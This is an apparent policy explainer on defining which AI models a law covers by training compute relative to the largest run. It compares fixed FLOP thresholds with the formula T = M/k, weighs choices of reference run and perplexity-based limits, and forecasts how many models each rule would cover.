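# Defining covered AI models by their distance from the largest training run

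## Why fixed compute thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law covers an artificial intelligence model. The developer of a covered model may have to test it for dangerous abilities, secure it against theft or report to a regulator. Most thresholds now in law are absolute, meaning they stay fixed until legislators amend them. A relative threshold covers models that come within a set distance of the largest training run, so it rises as the largest run grows.

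Both kinds of threshold are measured in FLOP. One FLOP (a floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training consists of showing a model text or other data and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the data better. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute, which is different from a computer's speed, the number of operations it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 per week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 of these chips a week. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips are idle for part of the run while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

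People in the field describe these totals in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is a factor of about 3.2. This makes large differences look small, since reaching 10^26 takes ten times as many chips as reaching 10^25, or ten times as long.

### Compute as a first filter

Legislators worry about what a model can do and how much harm could follow, so the amount of arithmetic used to train it is an odd thing to measure. Its main advantage is that a developer can work it out from its own plans before training begins. Evaluators can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and nobody knows how many people will use it until it is on the market.

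Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), an explainer from the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the two usual ways to calculate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, the operations each chip can perform per second, and the share of that capacity the run uses. The other estimates compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. This formula holds for designs that use all their parameters on every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, it gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below any threshold in this section. The developer knows all of these quantities, at least roughly, before training starts.

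Compute is also a rough indicator of capability. Scaling laws describe a regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Greater capability brings greater risk because a more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, more dangerous if it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and more widely used, so its failures affect more people. Heim and Koessler also point to practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which largely serves the regulator's purpose. And because compute is expensive, the threshold does not affect small firms.

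Every link in that chain is loose, as Heim and Koessler readily admit. Some models that took vast amounts of compute may be harmless, and some small ones may not be. Their answer is to give the threshold a modest job. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and trigger evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results of those should decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. A filter like that can afford to be crude. It is harder to live with one whose meaning changes every year, and that is the difficulty with the fixed lines now in use or under discussion:

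- European Union, AI Act: 10^25 FLOP
- California, New York and Illinois, state laws on frontier AI: 10^26 FLOP
- FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress: 10^26 FLOP

Both numbers date from 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, used the 10^26 threshold that October, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December.

### The frontier grows

At the end of 2023, the largest training runs were those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The EU's threshold was just below the amount of compute these runs used, while the US threshold was above it and covered no known model.

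The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026), used nearly 10^27 FLOP by the best current estimate. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times piece, puts that at more than fifty million times the compute of GPT-1 in 2018. The underlying estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a large public database of training runs. A summary on Epoch AI's own site lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run instead, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the summary is probably out of date. The largest data centre in it has less than half the computing power of the largest one on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The Grok 4 figure was also uncertain from the start, because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which the institute describes as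 often vague.

The institute's estimates for earlier models come from Epoch AI's list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Comparing them with the Astra figure gives a sense of how out of date the two thresholds have become.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^25 line | Multiple of the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
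| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | nearly 100 | nearly 10 |

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November dashboard. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 4 to 6 times a year. Older papers often use 4 to 5 times, a figure from 2024. At 5 times a year, a fixed threshold falls another factor of 10 behind the frontier about every 17 months.

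Fivefold yearly growth is the best available estimate of the long-term trend, but it predicts next year's record poorly because the record moves much less smoothly. Epoch AI fits the trend to the top five models over several years, and the single largest run can be well above or below it. Grok-3 had already reached 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025, so the largest known run has only about doubled since then, while fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by more than ten. Grok-3 may have been an outlier, or developers may have found better uses for their chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it expected GPT-6 to reverse that. Growth may also slow because part of the past increase came from longer runs, which can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts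 later with better chips and methods will overtake it.

Even on the slower estimate, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 by April 2025 and about 30 had passed 10^25. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 81 and 165. Falling hardware costs also bring more models over the threshold. The dashboard shows chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023, and five years at that pace would cut the hardware cost of a 10^25 run to about a seventh. A rule that legislators wrote for a few very rich companies then covers firms with ordinary budgets, and the regulator has to read all their filings. Heim and Koessler cite the burden on smaller developers and the cost of oversight as reasons to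 raise the threshold.

### Methods improve

Fixed thresholds also go out of date because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces, rises as researchers find better designs, better data and better ways to train. Legislators could raise the threshold tenfold every year and a half to keep up with larger training runs, but that would not account for these gains in efficiency.

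Newer models score higher on benchmarks than older ones trained with the same compute. This complicated Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models whose developers had published too little. Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores by comparing these models with others of known training compute, and it had to exclude the less efficient models from the comparison. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the method would probably have overstated the compute used. GPT-5 is a clearer example, since it is more capable than OpenAI's previous flagship model but was trained with less compute.

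Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to train a model with some dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with designing a pathogen, falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 7 × 10^25 a year from now. That is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so a model with the same capability would no longer be covered there. During the third year, the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold as well, without any developer having cheated.

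Post-training makes this worse. It covers what developers do to a model after the main training run (pre-training), such as fine-tuning it on selected examples or rewarding it for good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts post-training compute towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because scaling laws describe only pre-training, partly because downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The last reason is weaker now, because it dates from 2024, before developers began to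 put serious amounts of compute into post-training. Counting this compute still doesn't solve the problem, because post-training improves a model much more than the same amount of extra pre-training would.

These are all reasons to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler conclude that the right direction over time is not obvious. If experience shows that models just above the threshold pose little risk, it should rise. The right level also depends on how many people are able and willing to attack with AI, and on how well hospitals, banks and governments can absorb an attack or a failure. Heim and Koessler think effective compute, which would adjust for better methods, is a better proxy for risk than raw compute. But it is much harder to measure, and a first filter needs to be simple to apply.

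### Tying the line to the largest run

A relative threshold deals with the growing frontier by arithmetic. Kumar and Manning call it a frontier-connected threshold, and it comes down to one division:

T = M / k

T is the threshold in FLOP. M is the reference run, which can be the largest training run to date or an average of several runs. The distance factor k sets how far the threshold lies below M. With k = 10, the threshold covers every model within one order of magnitude of the reference run.

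If GPT-6 Astra is the reference run, with M at 10^27 FLOP and k at 10, then T is 10^26 FLOP, the same as the current fixed threshold in the American states. If the largest run grows fivefold, T rises to 5 × 10^26, and the relative rule no longer covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though California still does.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the k implied by any fixed threshold. For the EU's 10^25 threshold, k was about 5 in December 2023, with Gemini Ultra as the reference run. It is now nearly 100, although no parliament voted for that change. A relative rule keeps k constant, which should also keep the workload fairly level. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for k = 10 is 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

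The formula M / k does not account for better training methods. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but the formula raises it whenever a training run sets a new compute record. Anyone mainly worried about a dangerous model from a modest training run has good grounds to prefer a fixed threshold, or at least to insist on a threshold cap, a fixed figure that the moving threshold may never exceed.

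The case for the formula is strongest in a treaty. A single legislature can replace an outdated threshold or let officials do it, but treaty parties have to agree with one another. A state whose companies train just above the threshold gains from raising it, while a state with no such companies loses little from keeping it low, and either can hold up a revision to extract something else. Putting the threshold in a treaty annex, a technical attachment that is easier to revise than the treaty itself, helps, but the parties still have to agree. If talks on a fixed threshold fail, the old number stays in place while the models above it go from a few dozen to a few hundred, and inspectors are overwhelmed or governments quietly stop applying the rule. With T = M / k, the parties only have to agree on k once, and the threshold keeps moving even if they never agree on another value. They do need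 a figure for M that all of them accept. That is easier to settle each year than a new threshold, but still not trivial, since one institute's public estimates of the largest run differ by a factor of two.

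## Choosing the reference run and the distance from it

To turn T = M / k into a working rule, a regulator has to decide which run supplies M, how to express the distance from it, and whether to measure models in FLOP at all. Kumar and Manning make the simplest choice each time. On the first day of a three-month period, the regulator takes the largest existing model as the reference. Until the period ends, the rule covers any newly trained model that is larger than the reference or within one order of magnitude of it. Kumar and Manning have in mind extra reporting or transparency duties for covered models. They also ran their forecasts with distances of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, which are distance factors of about 3.2 and 32.

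Fixing M for a quarter gives developers a number they can look up. Suppose the largest model on 1 January took 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26 FLOP until the end of March. In February a company finishes a run of 10^28 FLOP. The rule covers that model and a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model that a rival trains in March, because both exceed the threshold. On 1 April the threshold rises to 10^27 FLOP, and the rival can then train the same model with no duties.

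Large training runs can take longer than a quarter. At fivefold yearly growth, the threshold rises by about half every three months (the fourth root of 5 is 1.5), so a run that is 20% above the threshold when it starts will probably be below it when it finishes. A clause therefore has to specify which date's threshold applies. The start of training is the better choice because the developer then knows its duties before it spends the money.

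Kumar and Manning refer to Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues (2023), an early proposal for safety standards and licensing, for discussion of the idea. The appendix contains no rule based on distance from the largest run. Its only moving FLOP threshold falls by formula as newer models do better on standard benchmarks, whereas M / k rises with the largest run. The formula works much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. The main text comes closest to M / k, where some co-authors would prefer to define frontier models as those that use more training compute than already-deployed systems. That is a relative threshold with k = 1. A footnote quotes another 2023 definition, which covers models with capabilities close to or above the average of the most capable existing models.

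In the same year, a commenter on a web forum, who credited others with the idea, suggested that regulation should start at a percentage of state-of-the-art performance. A government agency would set the metrics and percentages each year after consulting the big AI companies. So people had already proposed most of the options below in 2023, though nobody had compared how they would work.

### Which run to measure from

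An invented example makes the comparison easier. Five firms have trained eight models between them.

| Run | Firm | Age in months | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14 | 10^27 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 × 10^26 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 × 10^26 |
| D | 2 | 20 | 3 × 10^26 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 2 × 10^26 |
| F | 5 | 1 | 9 × 10^25 |
| G | 4 | 10 | 7 × 10^25 |
| H | 5 | 9 | 2 × 10^25 |

Each rule here uses a distance factor of 10. For simplicity, each also applies to old and new models alike and covers a model exactly at the threshold. Firm 1 then trains a ninth model, X, with 10^28 FLOP, ten times the previous record. The next table shows the threshold and the covered models before X, then the new threshold and which of the original eight remain covered.

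| Reference run | Threshold before X | Covers | Threshold after X | Still covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ever | 10^26 | A to E | 10^27 | A |
| Largest in the past year | 8 × 10^25 | A to F | 10^27 | A |
| Second largest | 8 × 10^25 | A to F | 10^26 | A to E |
| Third largest | 6 × 10^25 | A to G | 8 × 10^25 | A to F |
| Average of the top five | 5.8 × 10^25 | A to G | 2.5 × 10^26 | A to D |

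Before X, the choice of reference run hardly matters, because a different k could offset it. For example, measuring from the third-largest run with k = 10 gives the same threshold as measuring from the largest with k of about 17. The choice matters when one run is much larger than the rest.

Under the largest-run rule, X exempts B, C, D and E. Model B took 8 × 10^26 FLOP, not far short of GPT-6 Astra, and it is exactly as dangerous as it was before X. A stays covered only because it is exactly at the threshold. Firm 1 owns both A and X, so it now has duties while all four of its rivals have none. That seems a perverse result for a safety law, and it also gives Firm 1 a good reason to lobby against the rule. Measuring from the third-largest run instead exempts only G.

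If the reference is the largest run ever, one outsized run that nobody repeats keeps the threshold high permanently. Using the largest run of the past year lets the threshold fall once that run is twelve months old. In the example, A has already dropped out of the window, so B is the reference. The threshold still jumps when X arrives, though, and when it falls, it may again cover models whose developers thought they were done with the regulator.

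A single very large run can raise an average sharply. X alone adds a fifth of its own size to the average of the top five, which rises more than fourfold. Averaging the logarithms instead (a geometric mean) limits the rise to a little over twofold and keeps E covered. The third-largest run is the median of the top five, and it takes three outsized runs to raise the median to their level. A single rich company might manage three, so the clause should count only each developer's largest run. The drawbacks of the median are that the regulator needs figures for several firms' runs, and that the threshold stays low for a while when the frontier really has moved, so small developers remain subject to the duties for longer.

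Anderljung and colleagues discuss a more ambitious reference, the most capable model shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The law would then apply only to models likely to exceed that model's capabilities. If evaluators had cleared C, and compute were used to estimate capability, the law would cover A, B and X. Training X would exempt nobody, because the line would move only when somebody had shown a larger model to be safe. That is a much better reason to move it than somebody having spent more money.

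It is also much harder to operate. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a new model can use less compute than the cleared one and still be more capable, because of a better algorithm or dataset. The regulator would have to separate trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies guard closely. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest a cruder version for safety standards, in which developers would avoid large jumps in compute. A jump would be defined as some multiple of the compute used to train the largest "known to be safe" model, adjusted for more efficient methods.

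### A developer's own previous model

A rule can also compare a developer's new models with its own earlier ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic lengthened the time limit from three months because the shorter cycle led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

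Effective compute multiplies the growth in raw compute by the gain in efficiency. The current policy gives the example of a 3× increase in compute and a 3× improvement in algorithms, for a total of 9×. If that were a year's progress, a fourfold increase in effective compute would take between seven and eight months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. Anthropic counted from the last comprehensive assessment, so two successive steps of 3× multiply to 9× and trigger a new assessment. A company that compared each model only with the one before could keep taking 3× steps without ever triggering one.

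Among the eight runs, a 4× trigger on raw compute gives odd results. B used only 2.7 times as much compute as Firm 2's earlier model D, so it doesn't trigger an assessment. F used 4.5 times as much as H, so Firm 5 has to run a full set of tests on a model with about a ninth of B's compute. Firms 1 and 3 have only one model each, so they need another rule to cover them. On the other hand, X triggers an assessment for Firm 1 and doesn't affect any other firm. Comparing a company's models with its own earlier ones is a good way to schedule repeat tests at a company that already has duties, but a poor way to decide which companies should have them.

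The policy no longer uses the multiple. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to a general risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For models in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days if it finds that their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed.

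Anthropic still compares new models with its own earlier ones, but it now uses its judgement instead of a number. That suits a voluntary policy, because Anthropic can account for a better training method that a compute figure would miss. It would work less well in a statute, because an inspector can check whether a company's compute has quadrupled but would struggle to prove in court that a model was "significantly" more capable than the last one.

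### A factor, a rank or a time lag

With the largest run as the reference, and before X, a factor of 3.2 covers A, B and C. A factor of 10 adds D and E, and a factor of 32 adds F and G. A developer that knows M can do the division itself.

A rank rule covers a fixed number of top models, such as the top five or ten. In the example, the top five are A to E, the same models covered with k = 10. When X arrives, the top five become X and A to D, so only E drops out. A rank rule therefore handles an outsized run about as well as using the second- or third-largest run as the reference. It also keeps the caseload fixed, which helps a regulator with a small staff.

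The problem is that the rule covers a fixed number of models, whatever they can do. If all eight runs were a thousand times smaller, it would still cover five, the smallest of which, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would be very small by current standards. If they were a thousand times larger, it would exempt F, at 9 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about ninety times the largest known run today. A top-ten rule would cover all eight at any scale, including H, which has a fiftieth of A's compute.

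The factor rule doesn't depend on absolute scale either, because multiplying every run by a thousand multiplies the threshold too. But it does depend on how many firms are near the frontier. Suppose three more firms each train a model with 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The factor rule with k = 10 now covers eight models. The top-five rule covers A, B and the three new models, and drops C, which was previously the third-largest. If every firm but one falls a hundredfold behind, the factor rule covers one model, while the top-five rule still covers five. It seems right for a law about danger to cover more models when more firms reach the frontier, even if the changing caseload is harder to budget for.

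Rank also makes planning difficult, because a developer can't tell whether its run will rank in the top five until its rivals have finished theirs. The three-month snapshot would help, since the regulator could set the line for the quarter at the compute of the fifth-largest model on 1 January. But any number of new models could then cross that line, so the regulator would lose its fixed caseload. The rule would become a factor rule with the fifth-largest run as its reference and k = 1.

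A time lag covers any model with at least as much compute as the record-holder had some number of months ago. Legislators may find this the easiest form to explain: the law covers whatever the leaders could afford eighteen months back. If the largest run grows by a factor g each year, a lag of L months is equivalent to

k = g^(L/12)

At fivefold growth, a lag of 12 months gives k = 5 and a lag of about 17 months gives k = 10.

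Growth is rarely that smooth, and the lag rule works less well when it isn't. In the example, D held the record 18 months ago, so an 18-month lag covers A to D. A held the record 12 months ago, so a 12-month lag covers only A. With the 18-month lag, X does not affect the threshold for the first 18 months, which gives the regulator time to react, but then the threshold jumps to 10^28 and exempts every smaller model.

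A lag also works poorly on real runs. The largest known run has only about doubled since early 2025, so a 12-month lag would now amount to a k of about 2. A 24-month lag would reach back before Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and give a k of nearly 10 or more. If the frontier stopped growing, the lag rule would eventually cover only models that equal or beat the record, however many dangerous ones were just below it. A factor would still cover the same range below the record, and for compute it is the safest of the three forms.

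### Compute or measured capability

All of these rules could measure what models can do instead of compute, which would capture improvements in training methods that a compute figure misses. However, the forum proposal to use a percentage of state-of-the-art performance would set a different standard on every test. If the best model scores 98 out of 100, a threshold at 90% of the best score is about 88, and dozens of models may pass it. On a harder test where the best model scores 10, the threshold is 9, and perhaps only one model passes.

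An index that combines many benchmarks is a steadier measure. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A distance of 14 points is therefore about one year, and a time lag makes more sense here than for compute. The measurements are still rough. For o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, the 90% confidence interval runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress. Benchmark scores also come too late for Anderljung and colleagues, who want a developer to know before training whether the law will apply.

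In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that falls between the two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, which is what a model would score if it always narrowed the next token to two equally likely options.

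Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

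This proposal sets fixed ceilings on development, so it is not itself a relative threshold. But a relative threshold could use the same unit, for instance by covering every model whose loss is within some margin of the lowest. Loss has a great advantage over compute because it falls with better methods as well as with bigger runs. A commentator at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

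Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability measure. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

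OpenAI's curve supports the objection. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. A threshold tied to the lowest loss would have barely moved during those years, even though models became far more capable. A compute threshold that counts only pretraining has the same weakness.

Kaplan's next objection is that a developer can make a model's perplexity worse without making the model worse, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could surely be extremely capable but would do badly at predicting ordinary text, where Z turns up regularly. They still think the limit would be good, though less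 good than other ways of slowing development. A limit based on compute would be harder to game in this way.

The last of the three is about incentives. If a limit applies only to pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related worry from Anthropic's reply, that labs could use a pause in pre-training to find better training methods.

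A relative rule also has to compare models from different companies, which is a further problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 1,050 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,750, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but differences in training data would remain. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first, which would make perplexity more useful for comparing a developer's own models than for finding the industry leader.

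The distance would be hard to set as well. Pachocki concedes, in the summary by Larsen and colleagues, that nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach. Scaling laws usually take the form

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the floor, and a and b are constants. Ten times more compute shrinks the gap between L and E by a fixed proportion. As models approach the floor, a margin of 5% in L corresponds to a wider and wider range of compute, and without knowing E a legislator can't say how wide.

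Kaplan's answer is to also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss. A coverage rule should probably keep measuring the moving line in compute, count post-training towards it, and add measured capability as a second trigger. That trigger should be able to bring in a model below the line but never exempt one above it, so that a developer can't escape coverage by making its model look weak.

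## Estimating how many models the rule will cover

Before it settles on k, a regulator needs some idea of the caseload. A small office can read the risk reports for fifteen models a year but not for two hundred. Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers for both kinds of threshold up to 2028. They start with all the computing power the world devotes to AI and divide it up until they reach individual models:

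1. Project the total compute available for AI in each year. Kumar and Manning assume that it grows 4.1 times a year.
2. Take the share that goes into training models that developers release. The rest answers users' queries, runs experiments or trains models that stay in-house.
3. Give part of that training compute to the year's largest run.
4. Spread the remainder over smaller models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, according to Epoch AI's database of notable models.

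After that, they only have to count the models above a given threshold. Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so they run the calculation for many scenarios and take a 90% interval from the results.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 | All models by the end of 2028 |
| Fixed, 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 | All models by the end of 2028 |
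| Relative, k of about 3.2 | 6 to 8 | – | New models per year |
| Relative, k = 10 | 14 to 16 | – | New models per year |
| Relative, k of about 32 | 20 to 24 | – | New models per year |

Each range in the relative rows runs from the lowest to the highest yearly median for 2025 to 2028, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The fixed figures are running totals and the relative ones are yearly, so comparing 165 with 15 overstates how much a relative rule would reduce the work. From 2025 to 2028, a relative rule with k = 10 would cover roughly 56 to 64 models. The 10^26 threshold would cover about 81 in the same period, its full running total, because no known model had crossed it before 2025. The difference is fairly modest, but it widens every year because Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models above the fixed thresholds than the year before.

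If a developer only has to file one report when it releases a model, the regulator should budget for the number of models newly covered each year. If the duties last as long as the model is on the market, the regulator should budget for the running total, and also needs to know whether older models drop out when the threshold rises.

### Why the relative count stays level

Kumar and Manning assume fourfold growth in compute, yet their relative counts barely change. A simplified reconstruction with round numbers instead of their scenarios is enough to explain why.

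Let C be the compute that goes into training all the models released in a year, M the largest run, and s the largest run's share, so that s = M / C. Suppose that 90% of C goes to models within a factor of ten of M. Suppose also that these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which means there are as many between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP as between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27. The average model in that range then takes 0.39 M (0.9 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). Dividing the compute by the average size gives the number of models, N:

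N = 0.9 C / 0.39 M = 0.9 / (0.39 s)

If M is 10^27 FLOP and s is 0.16, then C is about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Ninety per cent of that is 5.6 × 10^27, enough for about 14 models at an average of 3.9 × 10^26 each. If every run is five times larger the next year, C and M both grow fivefold, s stays at 0.16, and there are still about 14 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

If the even spread continues below that range, the formula simplifies to

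N = ln k / s

for any distance factor k. With s = 0.16, it gives 7 models for a k of 3.2, 14 for a k of 10 and 22 for a k of 32. All three are within the ranges that Kumar and Manning forecast, so the reconstruction probably captures most of what drives their result.

Because the number of covered models grows with the logarithm of k, widening the distance adds models slowly. Doubling the number from 14 to about 29 takes a k of 100. A legislature that finds its rule covers slightly too few models will have to raise k by a lot.

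The same reasoning applies to a fixed threshold F. The number of new models above it is ln(M / F) / s, which rises by about nine a year if M grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. With Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP as the record for 2025, the formula gives 10, 18, 27 and 36 new models above 10^26 FLOP in the years 2025 to 2028, for a total of 91, reasonably close to the forecast of 81. The fixed threshold covers fewer models than the relative one in 2025 but more than twice as many by 2028.

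The 4.1 figure looks too high. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. Using a lower rate hardly matters, and it doesn't change the relative count at all. If M grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, the four-year total above 10^26 falls from 91 to 83, and with a factor of 2.5 it falls to about 73.

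The count does depend on s, the largest run's share of the year's training compute. With k = 10, the rule covers about 46 models instead of 14 if that share is only 5%, and about 5 if it is half. The count is stable only as long as market concentration is, and fixing k does not keep that concentration steady.

Evidence on how concentrated computing power is can help estimate s, though it doesn't measure s directly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half. Many chips therefore belong to other companies that could in principle train large models, which would lower s and raise the number of covered models. But the leading labs are adding compute faster than the rest of the world, which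 may raise s.

### How stable the count has been

The simplified formula can be tested against Kumar and Manning's own data. The table shows how many models came within a factor of ten of the largest run each year, and the value of s that the formula would need to produce that number.

| Year | Models within a factor of ten | Share s implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 (observed) | 0.33 |
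| 2021 | 19 (observed) | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 16 (observed) | 0.14 |
| 2023 | 11 (observed) | 0.21 |
| 2024 | 31 (modelled) | 0.07 |

The observed average is 13, so a forecast of 14 to 16 is sensible as a long-run figure, but it is a poor guide to any particular year. The count nearly tripled from 2020 to 2021 and again from 2023 to 2024. Four observations are also too few to show whether the count is steady or slowly rising. A regulator that hired enough staff for 15 models would have needed only half of them in 2020 and had far too few in 2024.

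A plausible cause of the jump in 2024 is that the compute record stopped rising. On Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, none of the 2024 models with a compute estimate exceeds the 5 × 10^25 FLOP of Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. When the record stays the same and other developers buy more chips, more of their models reach the range just below it. A relative threshold is therefore likely to cover the most models when the record stops rising, and the fewest just after someone trains a model far larger than the rest.

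### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month after Kumar and Manning's paper, makes a separate projection that works in the opposite direction. Epoch AI first projects the largest run from the money spent on its chips, the chips' performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes a total number of notable models per year and distributes them below the largest run in the pattern of 2010 to 2024.

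Epoch AI's median projection has about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81 only at the end of 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI's. Raising the fixed threshold doesn't keep the number of covered models low for long. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26, and there are over 100 of them by 2030.

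Epoch AI also worked out a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after disappointing progress, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| Scenario for 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, per year | All notable models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
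| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

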